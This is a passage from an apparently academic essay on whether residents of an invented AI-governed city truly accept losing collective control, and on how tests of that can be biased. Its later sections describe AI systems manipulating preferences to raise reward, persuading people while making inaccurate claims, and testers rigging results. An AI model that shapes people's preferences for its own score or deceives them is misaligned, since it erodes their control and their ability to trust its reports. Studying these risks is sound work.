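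Kazeev and Phan reply to the objection that these standards are products of one culture. They accept that their defence comes from within a tradition, but say that each standard can be checked against something other than popular opinion, as a forecast can be checked against what happens. They also reply to the complaint that their approach is undemocratic, saying that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms and that majorities have often supported discrimination.

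Their standard governs how an AI system behaves and does not list what is good for people, so it does not settle the city's question. The system that runs the budget could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful even though no resident can change its goals. A list of human goods would settle the question only if its author had decided, on the residents' behalf, whether to include a say in government. If the list includes it, all 800 contented residents are mistaken, even those who compared the two arrangements carefully. If the list omits it, their loss of it gives the tester no reason to doubt them.

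### How often a flag would be right

A tester who relies on the four tests has to allow for their errors. Suppose 240 of the 800 contented residents have deformed preferences and the other 560 have sound ones. Suppose also that one of the tests flags 80% of the deformed preferences and mistakenly flags 30% of the sound ones. All these rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

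| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed preferences | 192 | 48 | 240 |
| Sound preferences | 168 | 392 | 560 |
| Total | 360 | 440 | 800 |

Of the 360 residents the test flags, 192 (53%) have deformed preferences. A tester who tells one of the 360 that her preference is deformed is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A pass is more informative, since only 48 of the 440 people who pass (11%) have deformed preferences, compared with 30% of all contented residents.

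These percentages depend heavily on how common deformed preferences are. Let p be the share of people who have them, s the share of deformed preferences that the test flags and f the share of sound preferences that it flags. The proportion of flags that are correct is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If only 80 of the 800 had deformed preferences, p would be 0.1. The same test would flag 64 of those 80 people and 216 of the other 720, so only 23% of its flags would be correct. The test's error rates would be unchanged, but there would be fewer deformed preferences to find and more sound ones to flag by mistake.

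A second test can help. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The tester gives it to the 360 people flagged so far, and it flags about 154 of the 192 with deformed preferences and 50 of the 168 with sound ones. Now 75% of the people flagged twice have deformed preferences. But requiring two flags also raises the number of people with deformed preferences whom the tester misses, from 48 to about 86.

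If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, it will flag the same 360 people and the tester will learn nothing from it. The four tests carry this risk. A person who has adapted thoroughly may keep her preference when she learns new facts, be untroubled by its history, and approve of it after long discussion. If the tester counts these as three separate passes, she will be far too confident that the preference is sound. Comparing the city with one that kept its council is more likely to produce different mistakes, because it does not rely on what the resident says about herself.

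The true error rates would also be hard to find out. Doctors can check a quick test for a disease against a biopsy, but no one has an independent way of identifying deformed preferences, and theorists disagree about what makes a preference deformed. Counting the flags would not reveal the error rates either. If the test wrongly flagged 40% of sound preferences instead of 30%, and only 100 residents had deformed ones, it would flag 80 of those 100 and 280 of the other 700. The total would again be 360, but only 22% of the flags would be correct.

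### Ignoring a flagged preference or reversing it

With the original rates, the test flags 360 supporters of the AI system and passes 440, while 200 residents want the council back. The system wins by 440 to 200 if the tester ignores the flagged supporters, but loses by 560 to 440 if she counts them as opponents. The outcome therefore depends on how she treats the flagged supporters.

A failed test gives the tester a better reason to ignore a preference than to reverse it. The stuck thermometer shows 20 degrees whatever the weather, which is a good reason to disregard it but no reason to think the temperature is something other than 20. Likewise, a resident who trusts the system only because of its own published figures has given no evidence that she would choose the council if she knew more. To count her as an opponent, the tester needs a further reason to think she would oppose the system.

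The tester cannot get that reason from the numbers. Suppose that all 192 flagged residents with deformed preferences would prefer the council. If she counted them as opponents of the system and left the 168 wrongly flagged residents as supporters, the system would still win, by 608 to 392. The council wins in her count only because she wrongly counted those 168 as opponents too. For the council to have a true majority, more than 300 of the 360 flagged residents would have to prefer it. Even some of the 192 might not prefer it, since they might have approved of the system even if they had never lost the council.

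A test sometimes reveals an opposite preference. If a resident learns about the system's mistakes and then says she wants the council back, the tester can count her as an opponent, because that is now her stated view. The tester should still check whether that view lasts. Counting a supporter as an opponent is much harder to justify when she has not changed her mind and the tester is relying on a prediction or a comparison with another city.

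Breakey offers a different reason for ignoring adapted preferences in some decisions. An adapted preference can give a person good reason to accept or refuse something for herself, but it is a poor reason for deciding what opportunities other people should have. A woman who faces hostile employers may sensibly decide that she does not want a career, but that is no reason to keep her daughters from having one. Similarly, a resident who has stopped caring about local politics is free to stay at home on election day, but her indifference is a weak argument against letting her neighbours vote. This supports giving her preference less weight when the city decides whether to hold elections, but not treating her as someone who wants them.

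Ignoring people can also favor one side. Suppose the city's charter lets the AI system continue only if three-quarters of residents support it. Support is 80% among all 1,000 residents but only 69% once the tester leaves out the 360 supporters the test flagged, so the system would have to stop. If she also tested the 200 who want the council back and left out 60 of them, support would rise to 76% and the system would stay. She would therefore have to test both sides before leaving anyone out. Alternatively, she could discount the flagged answers as evidence of how well the system governs but still let all 1,000 residents vote on whether to keep it. Ordinary elections do not require voters to show that their preferences are sound, and a test that is wrong about 168 of the 360 people it flags is a poor reason to add that requirement.

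## Whether an AI could run the tests on people who have lost collective control

AI systems can already do much of the routine work of testing preferences. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used one to interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The AI asked fixed questions and devised its own follow-ups. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the accompanying surveys and experiments. At that rate, a tester could interview 1,000 residents of the invented city for $60,000 plus the cost of running the system, but interviews are only part of what the tests require.

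| Test | Data | Consent | Time | Power over people's situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored options | What residents choose once control returns, and what people choose who never lost it | The city's as a whole | Years | Authority to give control back |
| Full information | A fair record of the AI system, the old council and councils elsewhere | Each participant's | Months | None |
| Origins | How each person's view formed, ideally with evidence from before the loss | Each participant's, including access to her past | Hours, if records exist | None |
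| Deliberation | Arguments on both sides, including any that residents no longer make | Each participant's | Days, with a follow-up months later | None |

An AI could run three of these tests as an outside researcher, but for the restored-options test it would need the authority to hand back the budget. An AI with that authority either governs the city or acts for whoever does.

Getting the city's consent is also a problem. If the AI asks residents to vote on holding a trial, the 800 contented ones can vote it down, and they will be acting on the preference the trial is supposed to test. If the AI holds the trial anyway, it overrules people whose preferences may be sound.

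### Why collective control is hard to give back

A law school can offer a stonemason a place without changing anyone else's life, but nobody can return collective control to just one resident. If the AI let one woman set the city's budget, she would be the city's ruler. She lost a share in decisions that residents made together, and she can only get it back if the other residents get theirs back too.

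A council's worth to a resident also depends on how many others vote in its elections. Suppose 600 of the contented residents would prefer a council if at least half the city voted, but would otherwise keep the system rather than let a small minority run things. Each of them expects a third of the city to vote, so when the AI asks them one at a time, all 600 truthfully choose the system. If they had expected 60% to vote, all 600 would have chosen the council without any change in their values. The AI could discover this by asking each resident what turnout she expects and what she would prefer if turnout were higher or lower.

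Control also becomes harder to use the longer people go without it. Chin and colleagues describe four things a group needs in order to be in control: the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and an organisation whose parts pursue reasonably compatible goals. An election restores only the first. After ten years the council's engineers and accountants have retired, and a new council might decide to reopen a library but have no one who knows how to run it.

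Residents who see this council fail may go back to preferring the system, but they will have rejected a council that had no staff. Chin and colleagues mention giving up after a first failed goal as one way people lose the ability to change their goals. A fair test would therefore require rebuilding the council's capacity before asking residents to judge it.

The AI system could make this easier. A restored council could keep the system as staff and have the power to instruct and dismiss it. Repairs would continue, and residents could start setting goals again before anyone had relearned how to pave a road. The council would still need some inspectors of its own, because otherwise it would depend on the system for everything it knew about the system's work.

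Nobody can run the restore-now version of the test once the loss of control is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent when humanity has lost its influence over the future and has no realistic way to restore it, even if people go on living comfortably. If a tester could give control back, the loss would not be permanent by this definition.

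### When nobody is left to compare

The never-lost version of the test needs people who kept control. For the invented city, the AI could find them in neighbouring cities with councils, but there would be none if every city had adopted the same system. The AI could then use surveys from before the change, though the people surveyed would differ from today's residents in many other ways.

Some societies might keep collective control for longer than others, and they could serve as comparison groups. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts of gradual disempowerment for describing societies that slide into it without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI as well as for it, and political systems to diverge and adopt it at different speeds. But the societies that keep control longest may be the ones where people cared most about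 keeping it, in which case their attachment to self-government would be weak evidence of what people elsewhere would have wanted. A better comparison would be a place that kept control for reasons unrelated to its people's preferences, such as a town that kept its council only because its data centre was delayed.

### Pilots, fixed terms, natural experiments and earlier records

A city that is unwilling to restore its elected council could try councils in a few districts. Suppose it has twelve districts, picks four by lot and gives each an elected council with power over planning for six years. Because the districts are chosen by chance, residents who wanted a council are no more likely to get one. The AI could then compare what people in the four districts want with what people in the other eight want. The comparison is weaker than one might expect with so many residents, because everyone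 in a district has the same council, and one incompetent chairman could turn thousands of people against the idea. A district council also controls much less than a city council, so residents might reasonably see no point in electing people who have no control over the budget.

The city could instead bring back the whole council for a fixed term, say eight years, and then hold a binding vote. This restores the collective control that people lost, and the voters will have lived under both arrangements, which Elster would count in favour of their judgment. But a council that everyone expects to disappear may struggle to recruit good staff, and residents may not bother to learn how it works. A vote after a short term would also understate support for the council if attachment takes years to grow, as the evidence on new democracies suggests. Any mistakes would also harm the whole city.

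Natural experiments avoid the need to persuade anyone. A court might strike down the system's authority in one region for a technical reason unrelated to what people there want. The AI could then track opinion on both sides of the boundary, much as economists did with the division of Germany. But the AI cannot arrange such an event, and many of the likely ones would distort the result. For example, if a council returns because the system has crashed, residents will compare it with the system at its worst.

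Recording preferences before the loss is the easiest substitute. Suppose the AI had interviewed 500 residents before the city abolished its council, and 350 of them wanted to keep it. If 400 of the 500 prefer the system ten years later, at least 250 of those 350 must have changed their minds, because only 100 residents don't prefer the system. The AI could use the interviews to identify those who changed their minds by name.

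Whether people adapted or learned depends on why they objected, so the AI should ask in the first interview why they object and what would change their minds. One woman might say that she would accept the system if it repaired poor districts as quickly as rich ones. If she later accepts it and an auditor confirms that it does this, she had a good reason to change her mind. Another might object that residents can never dismiss the system. Residents still can't dismiss it, so if she later stops objecting, the AI has reason to suspect that she adapted.

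These records leave out newcomers and anyone who was a child at the time. The earlier preference may also be unsound, since people may have liked the council partly because they were used to it. But earlier records are the only one of the four substitutes that requires no change to how the city is governed.

### Simulated residents

An AI might try to avoid these difficulties by simulating the residents. It could build a model of each one from what she has said about herself, give it a description of a restored council and see what preference the model outputs.

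Park and colleagues made an early and influential attempt to simulate people. They gave a language model the transcript of each person's interview and had it answer survey questions as that person would. Because people do not always give the same answers twice, the participants also retook the survey two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports the main result from 2024, which was that the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people did when they retook it.

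A revision from November 2026 uses a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds comparisons. Choosing the most common answer to every question was right 59.3% of the time. Simulations based only on facts such as age, race and party did little better, at 60.4%. Simulations based on interviews reached 69.4%, and those that combined interviews with other survey answers reached 72.8%. When participants answered the questions a second time, they matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time. Detailed accounts of people's lives help a good deal, but much of the accuracy comes from questions that most people answer alike.

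The simulations were less accurate when people had to act or respond to a change. In economic games played for real money, interview and survey data did not improve the predictions. In five experiments, the best simulations overstated the effect on participants by a median factor of 4.9, although they predicted larger effects where the real ones were larger. An AI that used them to predict how residents would respond to the return of a council might greatly overstate the response.

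*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results with "digital twins", language models given detailed information about particular people. The researchers gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the twins and the people. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between twins and humans averaged about 0.20, so a twin's answer was a poor guide to whether its human would answer higher or lower than other people. The twins' average answers were about as far from the true averages as the averages of a random sample of ten people would be.

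The twins' answers correlated less closely with their humans' on politics than on other subjects. The twins also accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their humans did, and tended to treat technology as a safe tool under human control. Simulated residents with the same bias would be too willing to accept government by AI, so the test would miss some deformed preferences.

Newer models and richer material have reduced some of these problems. In the revised work by Park and colleagues, simulations agreed with the person they were based on 73% of the time and with a generic model 64% of the time, whereas the twins had been closer to the generic model. But Park and colleagues used established surveys, while many of the questions in the twin studies were new. When Peng and colleagues tested for people's tendency to stick with a default option, the twins showed it strongly in a well-known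 experiment and not at all in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the well-known experiment was in the model's training data.

Predictions about groups can be good even when predictions about individuals are not. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that shuffling simulated answers among the people they represent would leave the average unchanged, but the answers would no longer predict what each person would say. In their tests, digital twins could match average human effects while giving little information about who differed from the average. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that no language model using demographic facts beat the best conventional method at predicting individuals' answers on two major surveys.

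*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports that a model correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the differences between a group and its country on familiar opinion surveys, compared with 77% for a statistical model. Imam founded the company that sells the product. A simulation of this kind might give a useful estimate of what share of the city's older residents trust the system, but the AI could not use it to identify which of them had adapted.

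### A situation that nobody in the data has lived in

Imam also applied the model to a new case, the planned closure of part of a metro line. Given a standard estimate of how passengers respond to delays, the model predicted that 11.8% of affected riders would change their behaviour. Without that estimate it predicted 45%, and its answers hardly varied with the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows the right figure. Transport planners at least had a standard estimate to start from, but none exists for residents who get a council back after ten years under a capable AI system.

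Better accuracy on surveys would not fill this gap. A simulation could perfectly reproduce what the woman who loves the sea and her neighbour who adapted to fishing say about their work, and still not show which of them would leave if she could. Two simulations might both match 95% of what the contented residents say now, while one predicts that 700 of the 800 would keep the system if the council returned and the other predicts 300. Surveys of residents living under the system cannot show which is right, because the simulations differ only in what they predict would happen if the council returned.

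Researchers rarely check simulations on new situations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies tested a language model's predictions on new scenarios and compared them with human predictions. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), simulated answers to surveys of cybersecurity experts stayed much the same whatever year they were meant to represent. That is a serious weakness in a test of whether attitudes shifted after a loss. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that a simulation used to explore unknown scenarios must plausibly represent what causes people to act as they do, as well as make the simulated people believable.

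Language models are trained on accounts of life under elected councils and of countries that lost elections and later regained them. A strong model might combine this knowledge with a resident's interview and make a better guess than a human researcher would. But the writers it draws on disagree about the question at issue, as Elster and Baber do about the fox. The best check is to have the AI record its predictions before a pilot begins and compare them with what residents then do, as Imam plans to do for the metro. Until an AI passes such a check, its simulations are more useful for deciding which questions to ask residents than for answering on their behalf.

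### Everyday approval

People constantly rate the AI systems they use, and their ratings are much easier to collect than pilot results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how far such ratings can be trusted. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead people to believe something false, to let the AI make their moral judgments or to act against their own values.

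Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back regretting it and said things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that a user had acted against her values got much lower ratings than average, partly because regret was one of the signs. But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, presumably because they had not noticed. Ratings can therefore miss harm that people discover later or never discover.

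Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may instead reflect a "robust human desire to defer". People might like handing over decisions, and might still like it after careful thought. The researchers can't rule this out, because they studied single conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them.

Even a lasting desire to defer would not show that people accept losing control. The AI could offer residents three arrangements: an elected council decides, the system decides but residents can dismiss it, or the system decides and they cannot dismiss it. Suppose 650 of the 800 contented residents choose the second. They want the system to decide, but they also want to be able to take decisions back. Only the other 150 might have accepted the loss of control, so the AI could concentrate its further tests on them.

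The study also concerns individuals, and its measure would not detect the loss of collective control. Sharma and colleagues count a person as empowered in her situation if she sees it accurately, judges by her own values and acts on them. They accept that even a prisoner can meet this standard. A resident who knows she has no say in the budget, and acts sensibly given that fact, would meet it too.

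### Asking what people care about

Ratings show that someone approves of the system, but not why. One resident may prefer it because it treats poor districts fairly, and another because everyone she knows prefers it. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems and institutions need richer descriptions of what people value, which separate lasting values from passing wants, social pressure and addiction. They use "full-stack alignment" to mean fitting AI systems and the institutions around them to these values at the same time. Like Nussbaum, they doubt that correcting preferences for missing information is enough, because deciding what counts as full information requires a value judgment.

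One method they describe, Moral Graph Elicitation, begins with a language model interviewing each participant. It presents a difficult case and asks what the participant would pay attention to in making a good choice. In one case, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to have one, as the Bible says. On reflection, they cared about whether she could talk to trusted people with more life experience, and whether her choice fitted her own faith. Participants then compare pairs of values and judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one to the other in that situation. The researchers combine these judgments into a graph and look for the values that people tend to regard as wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

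In the city, an interview like this could reveal whether contented residents care about quick repairs, fair treatment or being able to dismiss their rulers. It would help with the origins test, because the AI could ask when each concern became important. It would also help with the deliberation test, because residents could discuss their reasons as well as their conclusions. But the basic difficulty would remain, because the same residents judge which values are wiser. If they have all stopped caring about being able to dismiss their rulers, that value will rank low in the graph.

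Edelman and colleagues also suggest that AI representatives could use such records to act for people when decisions come too fast for ordinary democracy. They criticise systems that only extrapolate from past preferences, because these lack accountability and assume that people never change. They want representatives to justify decisions in terms of people's values. Even if a city governed this way served its residents very well, the residents would lack control as Chin and colleagues define it unless they could correct or dismiss their representatives. Otherwise, the representatives would be setting the goals.

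### Which tests are most feasible

The deliberation test is the easiest for an AI to run well with people who have already lost control. It requires a few days of each participant's time but no authority over the city. An AI can moderate the deliberation and write out the arguments that residents no longer make, as long as people on both sides check those arguments.

In the second test, the full-information test, an AI can patiently explain the system's record to each resident in whatever order the experiment requires. But participants have to keep taking part for months, and no one can tell them how the council would have done over the same ten years.

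The origins test comes third. With only a resident's memory to go on, the AI may be unable to find out how her preference formed ten years earlier, though explaining it to her would take only an hour. If the AI had interviews from before the loss, this test would come first, because the AI could show each resident her own earlier words and ask what had changed.

For the last test, restored options, actually returning control would require legal authority, the cooperation of the whole city and years of rebuilding. The version based on never having lost control requires a place that kept its council. Simulating a return of control would take an afternoon, but for now the result would be a guess.

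The AI should not settle for the easier tests for that reason. All three depend heavily on what residents say while still living under the system, and a person who has thoroughly adapted to it can pass them all. A city that is about to hand over its budget can do better by recording interviews with residents while they still have a council, leaving a few districts out of the change, and setting a date for a binding vote on whether to take control back.

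## How the tests can be manipulated by whoever runs them

An AI system that runs a city is often the AI best placed to test whether residents accept it. It already holds the city's records, talks to residents every day and has the authority to hand control back. Its operators also have the most to gain from a particular answer. People who want the old council back might run the tests instead, but they have an interest in the result too. Either side could bias the result without falsifying any replies, because every test leaves the tester choices that can determine the outcome.

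A tester can certify contentment that suits whoever is in power by letting deformed preferences pass. The tester can also dismiss inconvenient views as deformed, whether they belong to contented residents or to objectors.

### Which council comes back

A tester can change the result of the restored-options test by choosing which version of an option to offer, even while counting every answer correctly. Suppose that 500 of the invented city's 800 contented residents would choose a council with trained staff that kept the AI system for repairs. Only 300 would choose it if each household had to pay $200 a year for it, and only 100 if it would dissolve after six months. A tester who wants to certify the residents' contentment can offer the six-month council and report that 700 of the 800 turned down self-government. One who wants to discredit it can offer the staffed council without mentioning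 the cost, then report that 500 of them had only been making do.

The tester also chooses when to run the test. A vote held the week after the system wrongly shuts off a district's water will go differently from one held after a mild winter with no potholes. Even a hint that the council might return could provoke reactance.

In the never-lost version, the tester picks the comparison city, and could choose a neighbour with an admired council or one whose mayor is in prison. The tester can also wait for the results and then choose which version to report. Anyone in the stonemason's position passes the restore-now version and fails the never-lost one, so a tester who waits can classify all such people either way.

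### Which facts, and whose history

A tester can rig the full-information test without lying. For example, over ten years the system might have cut the average wait for a repair from forty days to six, and also closed three libraries without a hearing. The tester decides which of these facts is relevant, which to present last and which to illustrate with a film. If, as Velleman argues, there are many ways to represent the same facts, a tester can defend almost any presentation as vivid.

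The tester also decides when someone knows enough. If a contented resident still prefers the system after hearing ten facts, a tester who opposes it can use Brandt's demand for repetition as an excuse to say that the resident hasn't absorbed them yet and go on to an eleventh. If an objector changes her mind after the third fact, a tester who favors the system can stop there.

The easiest way to manipulate the origins test is to tell an unflattering history of only one side's preference. Every preference has causes, so the tester can always find material. If such a history makes 30% of the people who hear it unsure of their view, whichever side they are on, and the tester leaves unsure people out of the count, then the tester can remove 30% of either side by choosing which side hears its history.

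| Who hears an unflattering history | Supporters left | Objectors left | Support for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Both sides | 560 | 140 | 80% |
| Supporters only | 560 | 200 | 74% |
| Objectors only | 800 | 140 | 85% |

Under the charter's three-quarters rule, a tester can remove the system from power by explaining only to its supporters where their opinions came from.

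### Who deliberates, and for how long

In a deliberation test, the tester sets the agenda. A weekend spent discussing how to improve the bus timetable will turn up few complaints about who sets the timetable. A tester who recruits through the system's own app will mostly get people who use its services, while one who recruits at meetings of the old council's former staff will get mostly people who don't. In a group of thirteen, it matters whether there is one objector or six. An AI moderator also decides whose point to take up and how to summarise it.

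A tester can also manipulate the result, less obviously but just as effectively, by choosing when to stop. Suppose a group talks for five evenings and is polled after each. Opinions fluctuate, so each poll has a 20% chance of showing a majority against the system by luck alone. If the polls are independent, a tester who can stop at the first such majority, instead of naming one evening in advance, raises the chance of getting one from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real opinions carry over from one evening to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20%.

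Finally, a tester who has not said beforehand which answer would count as a pass can dismiss anyone by interpreting either answer as a failure. If a contented resident changes her mind, the tester can say that her contentment was deformed, and if she doesn't, that she has adapted too thoroughly for any test to reveal it. The tester can also call an objector nostalgic if he gives way and embittered if he holds out.

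### Answers given with the consequences in mind

The people taking a test can manipulate it too, once they know what the tester will do with their answers. If residents learn that the tester discounts anyone who can't name something the system denies them, they will come prepared with an example, and campaigners on both sides could hand out lists of examples.

People can also exaggerate how strongly they feel. Suppose the city asks everyone to rate the system from 0 to 100 and will keep it if the average is at least 50. The 800 supporters would honestly give it 60 and the 200 objectors 20, for an average of 52. If the objectors all answer 0 instead, the average drops to 48 and the city scraps the system. If the supporters expect this and answer 100, the average rises to 80. The ratings then show only which side each person is on, not how strongly she feels.

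A binding majority vote between two options removes the incentive to misstate a preference, because nobody gains by voting for the option she likes less. But it records less information and doesn't show how a preference formed. The tester could instead hide the consequences of the answers, but this deceives people about a decision that affects them, and it will work only once. Fear of the governing system may also distort the answers.

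### How far an AI can move opinions in conversation

A tester who uses an AI to inform residents or moderate their discussions can also use it to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about political issues, 707 in all. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

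The instructions given to a model made a large difference. A model told to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than one point, but training helped more. The researchers built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade best, and used it to pick each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial one. Someone could therefore rig a test in this way without a large budget.

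Accuracy fell as persuasion improved. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model with all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A tester who obeyed a strict rule against false statements might therefore lose very little influence.

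Experiments on voters in 2025 found smaller effects in a harder case. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. Support moved by two or three points out of 100, which is more than political advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine. Lin's team told the models to stay factual, but the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. An AI tester with even-handed instructions could likewise be less accurate about one side than the other.

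Participants in those experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Residents who think they are taking a test would have less reason to be on guard.

By 2026, AI could persuade people in writing better than experts could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned bonuses for success, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

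The AI's advantage came from the volume of its claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants' sense that a speaker had lied also had almost no correlation with the share of the speaker's claims that were false. A resident in a full-information test is therefore unlikely to notice if the facts are wrong, let alone incomplete.

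The AI's influence fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A tester who asks residents again after half a year will get a result much less affected by the persuasion, but a vote held the morning after it would reflect the full effect. A system that talks to residents every week could also keep renewing the effect.

Changing what people do is different from changing what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults, some of whom talked to an AI that urged them to sign a real petition. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while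 signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. A tester could therefore swing a binding vote by getting one side to turn out, and a survey of opinions before and after would show little change.

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people. An AI told to inform people neutrally would presumably change their views less, and less consistently in one direction. But the tester writes the instructions and could tell the AI to persuade, and an AI may also learn to influence people without being told to.

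### A system that gains by changing preferences

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what they do and reinforcing whatever scores well. If the score depends on people's preferences, and the system can influence those preferences, it may score higher by changing them than by satisfying them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a formal statement. Let θₜ stand for a person's state of mind at time t, including her preferences and beliefs, and let R(a, θ) be the score that someone in state θ gives to the system's action a. A system that collects scores as it goes along maximises

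R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + …

The system's actions affect θ as well as the world, so it can raise the total by producing people who give high scores. In the paper's example, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates being shown them at +100. By the third step the gains exceed the initial loss, so the system gets the highest total by converting him.

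The same thing can happen in the city over two years. Suppose the system's score each year is the number of the 1,000 residents who say they are satisfied. If it consults them about the budget, 700 are satisfied. It can instead spend the first year persuading them that they don't need a say. The campaign takes money from repairs and annoys people, so only 550 are satisfied that year. In the second year most residents no longer want a say, and 950 are satisfied with a system that never consults them.

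| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult residents | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Persuade them not to want a say | 550 | 950 | 1,500 |

Training on the two-year total favours persuasion by 100 points, even if nobody intends this and the system doesn't want power. An AI tester would have the same incentive to persuade if its developers scored it by how many residents passed or how pleased residents were with the test.

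The developers could score only the first year, in which case consulting wins by 150. But some kinds of influence bring immediate gains, as when a misleading headline gets a click, and scoring a short period misses the later harm. They could instead judge both years by what residents wanted at the start. If only 500 residents would have been satisfied in the second year by that standard, persuasion would total 1,050 and consulting would win easily. However, residents may have adapted before the scoring began. A system that serves their starting preferences then has an incentive to keep those preferences unchanged, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in.

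They compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people would not want, and others rule out nearly every action. The most cautious one allows an action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of inaction. The contented resident and the resident who wants her council back would disagree about almost any test, so a system bound by this rule could run almost none.

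There is some evidence that ordinary training does not remove the incentive. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, which predicts which replies people will favour and is used to train assistants. Its developers had trained it to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply more likely to disempower the user.

### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

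No tester can entirely avoid influencing preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of research showing that people's answers depend on the order and wording of questions, and on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. They conclude that people partly construct their preferences while answering. On this view, a test helps form the preference it measures, so the sensible aim is to control that influence.

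Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on an AI's influence. It should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values. She should be able to look back and endorse what happened. Her preferences should not shift too far or too fast, and her factual beliefs should not become less accurate. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her future options open.

The limit on how far preferences may shift requires a baseline, because the AI's influence is the difference, added up over time, between a person's preferences after dealing with the AI and what they would have been under some other policy. Suppose the city allows a shift of 5 points, and an interview with the AI raises support for the system by 12. Compared with no interview, the AI has exceeded the limit. But if the baseline is a human interviewer, who would have raised support by 8, the AI added only 4 points and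 stayed within the limit. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open because the right one varies with the setting, so whoever chooses it can decide whether the AI passes.

A strict limit on how far a test may move residents would also protect adapted preferences. If residents have come to accept something bad for them, a fair test might need to change their views a great deal. Kanwal and Tran recognise this difficulty and say that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Relying on residents' later approval is no safer, because those whom the system has talked out of wanting a say will be glad that it did. The advice to keep options open is more useful here. As long as nobody knows whether residents really accept the system, the city should keep the legal power and trained staff it would need to bring a council back.

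### Safeguards

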